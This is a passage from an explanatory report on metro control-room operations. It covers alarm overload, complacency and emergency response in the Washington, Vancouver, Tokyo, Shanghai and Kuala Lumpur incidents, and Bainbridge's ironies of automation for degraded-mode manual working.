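For the next five days, the system failed to detect almost every train that crossed the section. It sends speed commands only to trains it can detect, and a train without a command gets a speed limit of zero. Each undetected train therefore began to slow down, coasted onto the next section, was detected again and carried on. The NTSB found no record that any operator had reported this.

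On the afternoon of the accident, train 214 was close behind another train. Its operator was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop the train in the right place at stations. He entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. When the speed command dropped to zero, the train was too slow to coast out and stopped entirely within the section. The operator assumed the system was holding him back because of the train in front.

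Train 112, following in automatic mode, had also stopped, because the system could still detect train 214. About 39 seconds later, the system lost train 214 and cleared train 112 to run at 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train. The operator of train 112 pressed the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision at 44 mph or more. She and eight passengers died. Forty-eight seconds passed between the 55 mph command and the loss of power in the collision.

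### What the controllers could have known

The control centre's software raised an alarm when the readings from a track circuit made no sense, for example when a section under the middle of a train showed as empty. It raised about 8,000 of these alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits caused most of them.

Bobbing circuits set off so many alarms that the transit authority had classified those alarms as minor. If a controller did not respond to a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A symbol stayed on the track diagram until the readings looked normal again.

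Faulty circuits put more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the screens, so the software also removed, without raising an alarm, any train whose track readings had all vanished for 30 seconds. It could also remove a real train standing on a circuit that had stopped detecting it.

The NTSB considered whether controllers could have prevented the collision by acting on the alarms of the previous five days. It concluded that they could not have been expected to know a collision was coming or to warn either operator. Their screens were meant for managing traffic, not for warning of collisions. It was unclear what the authority expected them to do about such an alarm, and thousands of alarms a week would have "thoroughly desensitized" them.

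For the last 48 seconds, this judgement is hard to dispute. A controller would have had to notice a missing train among many symbols, work out that it was real, and reach the right operator by radio. Over the five days, the organisation as a whole had much more evidence in the work order, the stored alarms and a record of trains vanishing at the same place.

The investigators cited the 1993 complacency experiment in discussing the operator of train 112. They reasoned that she had probably come to trust the system and would have taken its renewed speed command to mean that the train ahead had left. But they did not blame the collision on complacency, because she did not have enough time to stop once train 214 came fully into view.

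### Two near-collisions at Rosslyn

The same kind of fault had nearly caused a collision four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a controller who was setting routes by hand after an equipment failure sent a train the wrong way at Rosslyn, and trains queued in the tunnel behind it. One stopped on a track circuit that did not detect it. The next train was running automatically. Its operator saw the train ahead, noticed that his own was not slowing, and stopped about 50 feet (15 metres) short. When the queue moved up, his train stopped in the same place and also went undetected. The operator behind him used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet (6 metres) away.

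Both operators could see the train in front without relying on the track circuits. The controllers had only their screens, which took train positions from the circuits. About an hour and a half later, an engineer discussing another fault happened to overhear a mention of the emergency braking and asked for the data. Stored records later showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988.

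Engineers then wrote software to search past data for trains that had vanished, using the rule that even a short train cannot clear a section less than three seconds after entering the next one. The engineers recommended running the search every month, but the authority could not produce any record that staff had done so. They also told technicians to test circuits in the middle as well as at one end, because the fault could leave the ends working normally. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the new test. The NTSB concluded that using it after the work near Fort Totten would have exposed the fault before the accident.

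### Eight seconds in Yokohama

Yokohama's Seaside Line, a small rubber-tyred railway in Japan, runs without staff aboard. At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus set off backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) attributes the accident to a broken wire and a design that did not allow for such a break.

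The motors received their direction through two wires, one for outbound and one for inbound. Vibration had rubbed the outbound wire against a steel edge until its insulation wore through, and the wire broke during an earlier trip that day. The train completed that trip and returned normally on the inbound signal. When it was due to head out again, neither wire carried a signal. The motor controller kept the last direction it had received, so it drove the train inbound, towards the buffer.

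The ground equipment had checked the direction before departure, but it read different wires, which correctly showed that the train had received the order to go outbound. The train's own check for backward movement did not work either, because it needed a signal from one of the two direction wires.

Two dispatchers were watching all the trains and stations, and a third was responsible for power and other equipment. They received no alarm before the train left. They first saw a message that the emergency brake had come on. A passenger then called from the train to say that it had run backwards, and station staff reported many injuries. When the dispatchers saw on a monitor that the train was against the buffer, they stopped all the other trains.

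The train hit the buffer about 8 seconds after it started moving. It was travelling at 25 km/h, and the buffer was designed for 10 km/h. Intervening in time would have been nearly impossible. The train had 24.5 metres to run and accelerated at roughly 1 metre per second squared. Assuming it could brake as hard as it accelerated, it would have needed half that distance to stop, so the brakes had to come on within about 5 seconds. In that time, a dispatcher would have had to look at the right picture, realise that the train was going the wrong way and send a stop command.

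This makes the accident weak evidence about complacency, even though the people on watch noticed nothing until it was over. The Japan Transport Safety Board instead concluded that when a train has no crew to notice it moving the wrong way and stop it, the system has to detect the fault itself. Six other Japanese operators of unstaffed trains already compared several sources of information about direction and held the train if the sources disagreed. The Seaside Line did not check the signal that reached the motors in this way.

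### What one alarm tells a controller

Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain has sensors that detect people and objects on the track at stations. McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review after two long shutdowns, found that these sensors had become a major source of delay. After staff made them more sensitive for safety reasons, alarms rose from between 275 and 300 a month to about 450, and emergency brakings rose from almost 125 a month to almost 275. Ageing equipment added to the problem.

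Most of the alarms were false, meaning nobody was in danger. A bird or a sheet of newspaper could set off the optical sensors on one line, and on another, a drink can under a passing train could press hard enough on the plates to trigger an alarm. Each time, a staff member had to go to the platform and check the track, which took from 3 minutes to more than 15.

The review does not say how many alarms involved a real intrusion, so any calculation of what an alarm is worth has to assume a number. Suppose that 10 people a month got onto the track, and that the sensors caught 9 of them before the change and all 10 after it. The chance that any one alarm is real is then:

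real intrusions caught ÷ all alarms

Before the change, 9 of 300 alarms were real, or 3%. After it, 10 of 450 were, or 2.2%. Each month, the more sensitive sensors caught one more person and produced 149 more false alarms. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher assumptions, still with 90% of real intrusions caught before the change and all caught after.

| Assumed real intrusions a month | Chance that an alarm is real, before | Chance that an alarm is real, after | Extra false alarms for each extra person detected |
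|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | about 750 |
| 10 | 3% | 2.2% | about 150 |
| 50 | 15% | 11% | about 30 |

Even the highest assumption leaves about eight false alarms for every real one, but that does not make the sensors useless. Suppose again that there were 10 intrusions a month, each lasting a minute, and that trains ran 20 hours a day at 33 stations. The chance of finding someone on the track at a given station at a random moment would be about 1 in 120,000. An alarm would raise it to 1 in 45, more than 2,500 times higher. When an event is rare enough, alarms can be very informative even though nearly all of them are false.

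Each intrusion alarm has a 1 in 45 chance of being real, so a staff member who checks 50 of them has about a one in three chance of finding only false alarms. The review suggested that SkyTrain's response staff might have "Cry Wolf" syndrome, though it did not measure how they responded.

In Vancouver, a sensor alarm made an approaching train brake without anyone having to decide whether the alarm was real. A false alarm therefore mainly caused delay, and the train stayed stopped if a controller ignored the alarm. In Washington, track circuit alarms had no effect unless a person acted on them, so when a controller ignored one, trains kept running over the faulty section.

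### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to have fewer false alarms. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect warning and diagnostic systems and found that systems that were right less than about 70% of the time were worse than having none. That figure cannot serve as a target for metro intrusion alarms, because problems were far more common in the experiments than intruders are on a metro track. But it suggests that a poor alarm can do harm as well as waste time.

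In Washington, repairing the 100 worst circuits would have removed most track circuit alarms. The NTSB supported the authority's plan to cut false alarms before adding real-time warnings of lost trains. For Vancouver, McNeil Management Services recommended newer laser or video detection, which might distinguish a person from a newspaper. Lowering the sensitivity would also have reduced the alarms, but risked missing someone.

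Ranking alarms helps only if the ranking reflects how dangerous each fault is. Washington's Metro ranked track circuit faults near the bottom because there were so many. About 5,000 alarms a week concerned sections that showed a train when there was none, which mostly delays service. The other 3,000 concerned sections that showed no train when there should have been one, which can cause a collision. Both kinds were classed as minor and disappeared after a minute. Putting the second kind in a higher class would have been a start, but controllers would soon have stopped treating 3,000 alarms a week as urgent.

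Where a hazard develops in seconds, an automatic stop is better than an alert. The accident and the arithmetic of reaction time are strong evidence for this. After the accident, the Seaside Line changed its trains so that the motors run only when they receive a direction signal, and the emergency brake comes on if a train moves without one. The drawback is more unnecessary stops, as Vancouver's passengers found. An automatic stop also has to use information that the fault does not affect. Washington already had automatic braking to keep trains apart, but it failed because it relied on the same track circuit that had failed to detect the train.

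The main remedy for the decline in attention itself is to give people active tasks. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested one version of this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a similar flight simulator. They handed the engine gauges back to participants for 10 minutes in the middle of the experiment, then returned the gauges to the automatic routine. Participants were poor at catching the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes, but caught significantly more after the manual period. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so it does not show how often people would need to take over during a full shift, or whether the effect would last for years.

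A metro could try the same idea by having controllers set routes by hand on part of the line during quiet hours. The interlocking would still be working, so a mistake would usually cause only a delay. Trains would probably be a little less punctual, since the British signallers scored lowest on average when they set every route themselves.

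## What does the control centre do in an emergency?

Once controllers believe an alarm, they work through a set procedure. They find out what has happened, keep other trains away, speak to the passengers and control any smoke. They then choose between running the train to a station and evacuating it where it stands. After that they cut the power if necessary, send staff and restore the service. The steps overlap in practice, since staff should set off long before anyone knows whether passengers will have to walk. At almost every step, controllers have reasons both to act at once and to wait.

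| Step | For acting at once | For holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the emergency | A fire or an injury gets worse while controllers check | Most alarms are false |
| Hold other trains | Keeps them out of danger and keeps platforms free | Trains that stop between stations strand more people |
| Speak to passengers | People who hear nothing start to leave | Early information may be wrong |
| Control smoke | Smoke spreads within minutes | Fans running the wrong way draw it over the passengers |
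| Run to a station | Passengers can step onto a platform | The train or the track may be damaged |
| Evacuate on the spot | Frees people from a train that cannot move | People on the track stop every train nearby |
| Cut power | Protects people on the track and ends a short circuit | Strands trains and turns off their ventilation |
| Send staff | They may be the only people who can see the problem | Stations lose staff while crowds build up |
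| Restore service | Ends the crowding | Someone may still be on the track |

### Working out what has happened

On a driverless line, the equipment usually reacts first, and controllers then have to work out why the trains have stopped. At 4:38 pm on 17 July 2014, screens in the control centre of Vancouver's SkyTrain showed that trains were stopping because they had lost contact with the control computers. Staff did not realise until 4:50 that all the affected trains were in the area controlled by one computer. The delay put nobody in greater danger because the trains had already stopped.

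Delay does more harm when the emergency is still developing. In February 2024 the manager of a Washington metro station reported fire and arcing, the electrical flashing that a damaged power supply can produce. The control centre asked for the fire service five minutes later, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons at Eastern Market Station* (2025). The metro's own police had already called it. An unnecessary call wastes one fire service journey, so there is little reason to wait.

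Controllers can keep other trains away by holding them at platforms or by making every moving train brake at once. A train at a platform can open its doors, so holding is better when there is time. A general emergency stop works faster but leaves trains between stations. SkyTrain ran a train every 108 seconds in 2014. McNeil Management Services, which reviewed two of its shutdowns that year, estimated that during a major stoppage nearly half the trains are at platforms and the rest are between stations.

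Passengers on delayed trains want to know how long they will wait, but controllers often don't know. In July 2014, SkyTrain controllers repeatedly promised news in another 15 minutes. SkyTrain afterwards began making announcements as soon as a delay starts and every two to three minutes until it ends. McNeil Management Services warned that people soon tire of a repeated recording and want facts they can use to plan.

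### When a stopped train is in danger

Stopping a train protects it from collision and derailment but not from smoke. If it stops in a smoky tunnel, passengers can leave only along a narrow walkway, and firefighters have to reach it on foot. If the train itself is on fire and can still move, the usual choice is therefore to run it to the next station. If the smoke comes from the tunnel ahead, controllers should keep trains out and bring back any that have entered. Either way, controllers have to delay cutting the power and keep a platform clear so that the train can reach a station.

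If the train cannot move, passengers have to walk, and the air flow determines whether they walk through smoke. Controllers should send fresh air from the end that people are walking towards, over the train and towards the fire. When the fire is ahead of the train, the fans should blow air in behind the train and draw smoke out beyond the fire. Running them the other way pulls the smoke over the passengers.

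Washington's controllers made that mistake on 12 January 2015. Cables feeding the power rail had short-circuited in a tunnel south of L'Enfant Plaza station. A smoke detector nearby went off at 3:04 pm, but a loose wire kept the alarm from reaching the control centre, according to the synopsis of the NTSB's *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016). Later alarms got through, but controllers had no procedure for responding to them. Their rule for the first report of smoke was to stop all trains in both directions. Instead they told the operator of a train with passengers aboard to look for smoke, as they routinely did.

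At 3:15 pm, train 302, carrying about 380 passengers, met heavy smoke just after leaving the station and stopped. Its operator, James Curley, told the control centre that the train was filling with smoke and had to go back. He testified that he repeatedly radioed that people were coughing and vomiting, and was told to stand by (The Washington Times, 2015). Meanwhile, the controllers let the next train into the station behind him. Train 302 lost power before it could return.

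At 3:16 pm controllers switched on fans in the station behind the train and set them to suck air out, according to an SBS report on the NTSB's early findings. This drew smoke from the fault back over the train and into the station. The controllers had no written procedure for the fans and no effective training in using them. The train's own ventilation added to the harm because, when Curley shut it down, it stopped at once only in the front car, and the other cars kept drawing in air from the tunnel. One passenger died and 91 people were injured.

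The power supply was another problem, because the current that can drive a train out of the smoke can also feed a short circuit. Progressive Railroading reported that a breaker at one end of the damaged section had opened at about 3:06 pm, but power kept flowing from the other end. Controllers opened the breaker there at about 3:50 pm, when train 302 had been in the tunnel for 35 minutes.

The NTSB concluded that the train would never have been trapped if the controllers had stopped all trains at the first report of smoke. It also found that they were not proficient in emergency procedures. "The right hand didn't know what the left hand was doing," one of them told investigators, according to Progressive Railroading. The accident is strong evidence that a written rule does little without practice. It also shows how much depends on the control centre when the people on the train need its permission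 to move. Curley could at least see the smoke and ask to reverse, whereas passengers on a driverless train would have had to explain the danger over an intercom.

WMATA's *NTSB Investigation Report, L'Enfant Plaza* (2016) says the operator had revised its emergency procedures and retrained its control-centre staff by June 2016. In 2020 the regulator still had to order it to train controllers on the fans and give them immediate access to the guide showing which fans to run. WMATA's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) Corrective Action Plans Tracker* (2025) lists the order as closed.

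Recent incidents suggest that controllers now handle the trains better than the fans. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons at Van Ness-UDC Station* (2026) describes how, during an emergency at another station, controllers told an approaching train to stop, turn off its ventilation and go back to the previous station. Curley had asked for the same thing in 2015. When a fire broke out on the power rail near L'Enfant Plaza in December 2025, controllers suspended service between there and Pentagon station and notified the fire service, according to the commission's *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons at L'Enfant Plaza Station* (2026). But when a train's wheel assembly caught fire at a station, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2026) found that the fans started at 9:27 pm, nine minutes after staff first asked for them. All three cases come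 from the regulator's reports on evacuations, so they may not be typical of how controllers handle smoke and fire.

### Two shutdowns in Vancouver

SkyTrain's trains stop automatically when they lose contact with the control computers. On 17 July 2014 a circuit board more than 20 years old failed in one of the four computers, and every train in that computer's area stopped. The newer spare boards had a different connector, so technicians took a board from a training simulator. They had the computer working again at 7:50 pm, more than three hours after the failure.

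About 30 minutes after the trains stopped, some passengers began to leave without permission and walk along the track, which has a walkway for its whole length. The temperature outside was above 20°C, and the older cars had no air conditioning. Controllers received a signal that doors had opened, but had no cameras to show whether anyone had got out, so they had to assume people were on the track and cut the power there.

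The power cut protected the people who had left the trains, but it turned off the ventilation in every train on that section, which gave more passengers a reason to leave. It also prevented those trains from moving. McNeil Management Services found that a delay of 5 or 10 minutes can grow to hours in this way. The last passengers got off at 6:38 pm, two hours after the failure.

Four days later the control centre itself failed. At 12:12 pm on 21 July an electrician working alone on a power panel during service hours caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. The control room lost its radio, telephones, public address system, cameras, lights and most of its screens. The train control computers were on a different circuit, so the trains kept running.

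The staff did not realise this and assumed the whole system had stopped. One screen with its own backup power still showed trains moving. The panel had no lights to show which circuit had tripped, and the circuit diagram was on a door elsewhere in the room. After 13 minutes the staff decided to reset the main switch. This cut power to the train control computers at 12:25 pm, and all of the nearly 60 trains stopped where they were.

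A better option was the software's controlled stop, which first moves every train to a station, where passengers can get off by themselves. The staff did not use it because they believed the trains had already stopped. They did not know where the trains were or whether anyone was on the track, so they cut the power along the whole line. Clearing the system took about three hours. McNeil Management Services recommended separating the power supplies, labelling the panel and doing such work only at night.

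Nobody was hurt on either day, so stopping was a safe state in the strict sense. It was safe partly because it was daytime, the weather was warm and the passengers kept to the walkway. The review noted that evacuation would have been harder in winter or after dark, and proposed lights along the edge of the walkway.

### One train at a time

Attendants reached the first stopped train on 17 July after 24 minutes, but many trains with an attendant aboard still had to wait because SkyTrain's rule for driving by sight allowed only one train to be driven by hand at a time. The rule exists because the computers do not protect trains they cannot track. In 2021, a train driven by hand hit another on Kuala Lumpur's driverless line.

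The rule that only one train may move at a time causes longer delays when more trains have stopped. Suppose that 14 trains stop in one computer's area, 7 of them between stations, and that each of those 7 takes 10 minutes to drive to a platform. The seventh arrives 70 minutes after the first starts to move, even if every train has an attendant from the start. McNeil Management Services recommended letting several trains move at once under defined conditions. Controllers could limit the risk by never allowing two trains onto the same stretch between stations.

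The review also proposed that staff reach any station within about 10 minutes to check an alarm, and any stopped train within about 20 minutes, although some places on the line are too far from a station to reach in that time. The 20-minute target would put someone aboard shortly before passengers are likely to start walking out. It is based on only two incidents, both on warm days, so people might wait longer in cooler weather or leave sooner if the train is packed.

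Getting staff to trains faster would have helped little under the old rule. An attendant who arrived after 20 minutes could have brought in one train by the half-hour mark, while passengers on the other six were still waiting. The two recommendations therefore depend on each other. Staff also need to go first to trains stopped between stations. In July 2014 many attendants helped passengers off trains at stations, where people could have got off by themselves, while trains between stations waited.

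SkyTrain had 40 to 45 front-line staff on duty for 49 km of line, 33 stations and up to 58 trains. McNeil Management Services estimated that meeting the new response times would cost about C$1 million a year. Putting staff on every train, where they would be present from the first minute of an emergency, would have cost almost C$20 million a year. The cheaper plan depends on large stoppages being rare, because no affordable number of roaming staff can reach every train at once.

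### Putting 58 trains back

When SkyTrain's computers lost contact with the trains, they also lost track of where the trains were. Repairing the computers did not restore that knowledge. Staff had to find each train, check the track for people and obstacles, drive the train by hand over a detection loop in the track and enter it into the system. This could take up to 10 minutes per train. For a full daytime fleet, one train after another, that gives:

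58 trains × 10 minutes = 580 minutes, or 9.7 hours

McNeil Management Services nevertheless put full recovery at 3 to 5 hours. The difference comes mainly from the time per train, which staff cut from 10 minutes to 5 between the two shutdowns. The number of trains in service also varies over the day, from about 40 to 58.

| Trains to re-enter | At 10 minutes each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
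| 40 | 6.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 58 | 9.7 hours | 4.8 hours |

The 3 to 5 hours match the faster method, and the times on 17 and 21 July fit the arithmetic fairly well. Re-entry on 17 July took 138 minutes, from 8:15 to 10:33 pm, which is about right for 14 or 15 trains at 10 minutes each if the failed computer controlled a quarter of the fleet. On 21 July the computers were working again at 1:13 pm and service was normal at 5:17 pm, or just over 4 minutes per train. Staff were still clearing passengers from the line for much of that time, so they probably re-entered trains in one area while they searched another.

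Newer systems can find their trains again without this work. Vancouver's separate Canada Line had an automatic restart, but SkyTrain left the feature out when it upgraded its software in 1994. McNeil Management Services recommended adding it, at a cost of about C$5 million over three years.

An automatic restart would have shortened the disruption on both days, but it would not have solved the whole problem. On 21 July the computers came back 48 minutes after the trains stopped, and by then passengers had been walking along the track for about 15 minutes. No software could safely have started the trains until staff had searched the line. If the search ended at about 3:25 pm, an automatic restart would have saved at most two hours of a shutdown that lasted nearly five hours. On 17 July the repair alone took three hours. Keeping passengers on the trains, or getting them off quickly at stations,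 matters at least as much as how fast the computers recover.

### Restoring power too soon in Tokyo

Pressure to get people off stopped trains can also lead controllers to act too soon. On 7 October 2021 an earthquake struck Tokyo as a driverless train on the Nippori-Toneri Liner, an elevated rubber-tyred railway, was leaving Toneri-koen station with 29 passengers. Controllers felt the shaking and held all trains at stations. The early-warning system sounded at almost the same moment, and three seconds later controllers stopped every moving train. The train was running at 49 km/h when its brakes came on. It derailed at a junction about six seconds later, and eight passengers were injured.

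The controllers followed their manual. The Japan Transport Safety Board calculated that an automatic emergency stop would have halted the train about 40 metres sooner, possibly before the junction. The operator has since automated the emergency stop.

The more serious mistake came later. The earthquake detectors had cut the power to the whole line, and five trains stood between stations. The controllers planned to restore the power section by section and move each train to the next station by remote control, at no more than 5 km/h, while they watched the track through cameras. This avoided the long wait for staff that passengers had in Vancouver, but it required both the train and the track to be undamaged. The derailed train's track camera had stopped sending pictures before the earthquake.

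At 10:48 pm a passenger called to say that someone was bleeding from the head and asked the controllers to move the train to the next station. The controllers agreed and restored the power at 10:53 pm. The first attempt failed within a second, and the equipment then automatically fed the section from another substation. Sparks flew along the train, smoke came in through the open windows, and passengers carried an injured person towards the rear. A fault cut the power again at 10:56 pm.

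The passengers had information that the controllers lacked. When one of them heard that the power was coming back, he or she wondered whether the train had derailed. Another could see that the front car was pointing the wrong way. If the controllers had asked over the intercom whether the train was standing straight, the answer might have been enough to stop the attempt.

At 10:57 pm the controllers sent two staff from Toneri-koen station, who reached the train at 11:13 pm, although it was only about 170 metres from where it had stood at the platform. If the staff had left as soon as the train stopped and taken just as long, they would have arrived at about 10:58 pm, five minutes after the power came on. Checking the train before restoring the power would have left an injured person on board for longer, but it was still the better choice because restoring the power exposed all 29 passengers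 to a possible fire.

The line's manual called for immediate evacuation after an earthquake of this strength but did not explain how to do it. Tokyo's transport bureau changed the manual in March 2023, so that after such an earthquake controllers may not restore the power until staff have checked all trains and structures on the line. Staff now practise this rule in drills. Its drawback is that undamaged trains also have to wait. Ishida and Ogawa (2024), in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake*, recommend cameras inside the trains so that controllers can see what has happened to the passengers.

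Power also returned too early at Eastern Market in February 2024. It came back on at 12:51 pm, a minute after the first report of fire and arcing, while passengers were still on the train, and stayed on until 1:00 pm.

### A door in Sydney and a flood in Dubai

In a much smaller incident in April 2025, staff in Sydney also moved a train before it was safe, running it with a door open. The equipment had held the train at the platform. The safe choices were to lock the door shut or take the passengers off, but either would have delayed the trains behind in the peak hour. Staff did neither, though they evidently saw the danger, because they stood guard at the door.

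The operator would be unwise to go beyond its tighter rules and remove the override, because a faulty door sensor could then hold a train in a smoky tunnel. A stronger safeguard would let a train move only at walking pace when a door is not confirmed shut, or only after a controller had checked the door by camera. A train at a platform is already in a safe place, so staff there can wait for that check.

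Controllers in Dubai faced a different kind of problem in the floods of April 2024. Heavy rain usually comes with hours of warning, so controllers can bring trains into stations and close the stations at risk before water reaches the track. Choosing when to close is hard, because closing early strands people who need to get home and closing late may strand them on a train. Dubai's transport authority now regularly tests its rewritten emergency plans. This addresses the weakness that the NTSB found in Washington, where controllers had a sound rule for smoke but did not use it. The tests are less useful against a storm worse than the planners expected.

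## What goes wrong when people take over by hand?

When the computers cannot move a stopped train, someone has to drive it. Engineers say a line is in degraded mode when it runs with part of its automation lost, under special rules and often by hand. The rules replace protections that the equipment normally provides. The changeover is the riskiest moment, because staff may remove a protection before the rule that replaces it is in force.

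### Which protections disappear

A metro can lose its automation in stages. If only the automatic driving fails, a person can drive while train protection still enforces the speed limit and the distance to the train ahead. If train protection fails too, the driver must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and controllers must keep other trains away. If the signalling fails along a whole stretch, staff use telephone working. Before a train leaves a station, they confirm by phone that the track to the next station is empty, and no other train may enter until that one has arrived.

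| What has failed | What the equipment still does | What people must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic driving | Enforces speed and distance, refuses conflicting routes | Drive by the signals in the cab |
| Protection on one train | Usually still refuses conflicting routes, but may lose track of the train | Drive slowly on sight and keep other trains away |
| Signalling on a stretch of line | Little or nothing | Let one train at a time into each section, by telephone |

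The last of these rules cuts capacity sharply. If a train takes 3 minutes to reach the next station and the calls take another 2, the line can run a train every 5 minutes at best. A line that normally runs one every 2 minutes would lose 60% of its service. Staff working by telephone are therefore usually beside crowded platforms and have a strong reason to hurry.

People who switch off an automatic protection can also forget to start the manual procedure that replaces it. On 15 March 2010, a Japanese subway train braked automatically 17 metres after leaving a station because its protection equipment had failed. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the control centre told the driver to switch the protection off and continue, but nobody set up the substitute rule for keeping trains apart. The train continued to its terminus and entered a route where another train was standing. The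 driver used the emergency brake and stopped about 60 metres short of the other train.

### Shanghai, 2011

Shanghai's Line 10 still had drivers in 2011 and began running fully automatically in August 2014, according to Xinmin Evening News (2019). On 27 September 2011 an electrician working at Xintiandi station damaged the power supply, and at 1:58 pm the line lost its signalling. Shine's *12 Metro officials sanctioned in big crash* summarises the report by the city's investigators, who found that the operator, Shentong, had authorised the work without switching off the power and without a backup plan.

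At 2:00 pm staff ordered a driver to stop in the tunnel between Yuyuan Garden and Laoximen stations. Dispatchers then directed trains by telephone. About 35 minutes later they cleared another train to leave Yuyuan Garden on the same track. The second train came round a curve at up to 54 km/h. Its driver saw the stopped train and braked, but hit it at 35 km/h. The collision injured 295 people.

The organisation's own staff had stopped the first train, so it had the information that would have prevented the crash. But China Daily's *Negligence cited in subway accident* (2011) reports that the dispatcher who gave the telephone order did not know exactly where the trains were. The rules required both the dispatcher and the station's duty operator to check that the section was empty, but neither did. A double check protects passengers only if each person checks independently, and an operator who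 receives a firm order from the control centre may easily assume that the dispatcher has already checked.

Lower speed would have been a further defence. Shentong said on the day that trains under telephone working were running more slowly than usual, according to the Associated Press (2011), but 54 km/h is hardly slow for a driver who cannot see round the next bend. The distance a train needs to stop depends on the square of its speed. If the driver began braking at 54 km/h, a train that would have stopped in the same distance was travelling at:

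√(54² − 35²) ≈ 41 km/h

Germany limits main-line drivers to 40 km/h when they have to clear a section on sight, which would have narrowly prevented this collision.

### Kuala Lumpur, 2021

The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur is driverless. Each train has two onboard computers that communicate with the control centre. At 6:26 pm on 24 May 2021, one of Train 40's computers failed. Staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under automatic control. At 8:13 pm the other computer failed and the train stopped in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations, according to the Selangor Journal's account of the official findings.

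The control centre sent a hostler, a staff member who drives automatic trains by hand, to take the train south to Dang Wangi, where the automatic system could pick it up again. The hostler drove it north instead, towards KLCC, where Train 81 was waiting with 213 passengers. Controllers had held Train 81 for about 10 minutes under a "manual route reservation", which keeps automatic trains off a stretch of track while someone drives by hand. They then lifted the block, Train 81 set off, and the trains collided at 8:33 pm. The crash sent 64 passengers to hospital, six of them to intensive care (Mohsen, 2021, *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*).

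The controllers knew that Train 40 was in the tunnel and that they could no longer track it, but they did not know which way it was moving. The hostler should have read out the numbers on the track markers along the way, which would have revealed the mistake, but did not, and the control centre did not ask for them. The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, said that conditions in the tunnel may have made the markers hard to read. The controllers then removed the only thing keeping the two trains apart without confirming that Train 40 was back under automatic control.

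These findings come from a committee led by the transport ministry's own secretary-general, Isham Ishak, and the minister presented them at a press conference. The minister denied a cover-up and said the committee had no power to apportion blame, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No cover-up in report on LRT crash, says Wee* (2021). The published account focuses on what staff failed to do, although it also describes weaknesses in the written procedures for drivers, according to The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures* (2021). Isham said there should have been a checklist, because a failure of this kind "seldom happens". This suggests the hostler and the controllers were doing something they had hardly ever done.

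### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem almost forty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who try to remove unreliable humans from a system leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These are the hardest cases, and people have the least practice with them.

Physical skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be out of practice after years of monitoring. Rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though their skills have faded. Because better automation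 gives operators less practice, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical and other process plants, where a shutdown can be difficult and expensive. The paper recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down, and a metro does this when it stops its trains. In Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, the trains had stopped safely and staff had at least 20 minutes before each collision. On a metro, the difficulty Bainbridge described therefore lies more in getting the trains moving again than in reacting to a failure within seconds.

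Later evidence supports the argument unevenly. Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments on automation and found that the more the automation had been doing, the worse people performed after it failed. On railways, *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines* (Hunter and McDermid, 2022) cites research in which drivers took longer to take over as the day went on. The increase was small when they drove by hand and much steeper when they watched the train drive itself. The paper also describes a Jubilee line train in London that, in September 2018, ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open. Its driver said he had "zoned out", and investigators thought the sudden change from too little work to too much had probably affected him.

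Both findings concern tired or bored drivers in the cab, and Hunter and McDermid concede that some of the tests pushed drivers to extremes for a short time. The findings provide little evidence about whether people forget how to drive. In both collisions, the weak skill was coordination (establishing where every train was and communicating this by phone or radio), and clumsy train handling was not the cause. Controllers coordinate this way every day on a line without automation, but on a driverless line they may need to do so only after a serious failure.

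### Can drills make up for lost experience?

Railway managers can reply that running a metro by hand is much simpler than flying an aircraft or stabilising a chemical plant. A train moves along one track at low speed and can stop at any time. Staff can practise the few fixed rules that cover most cases.

Suppose 60 controllers on a train line equally share 24 manual recoveries a year, so each handles one every two and a half years. If engineers halve the number of failures, the interval becomes five years. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable. A drill every three months would give each controller 20 practices between real cases. Training can therefore replace most of the lost repetition at modest cost, but it can't reproduce the pressure of a full platform.

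Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, training them on simulators. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Bainbridge also doubted the value of written procedures, since it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

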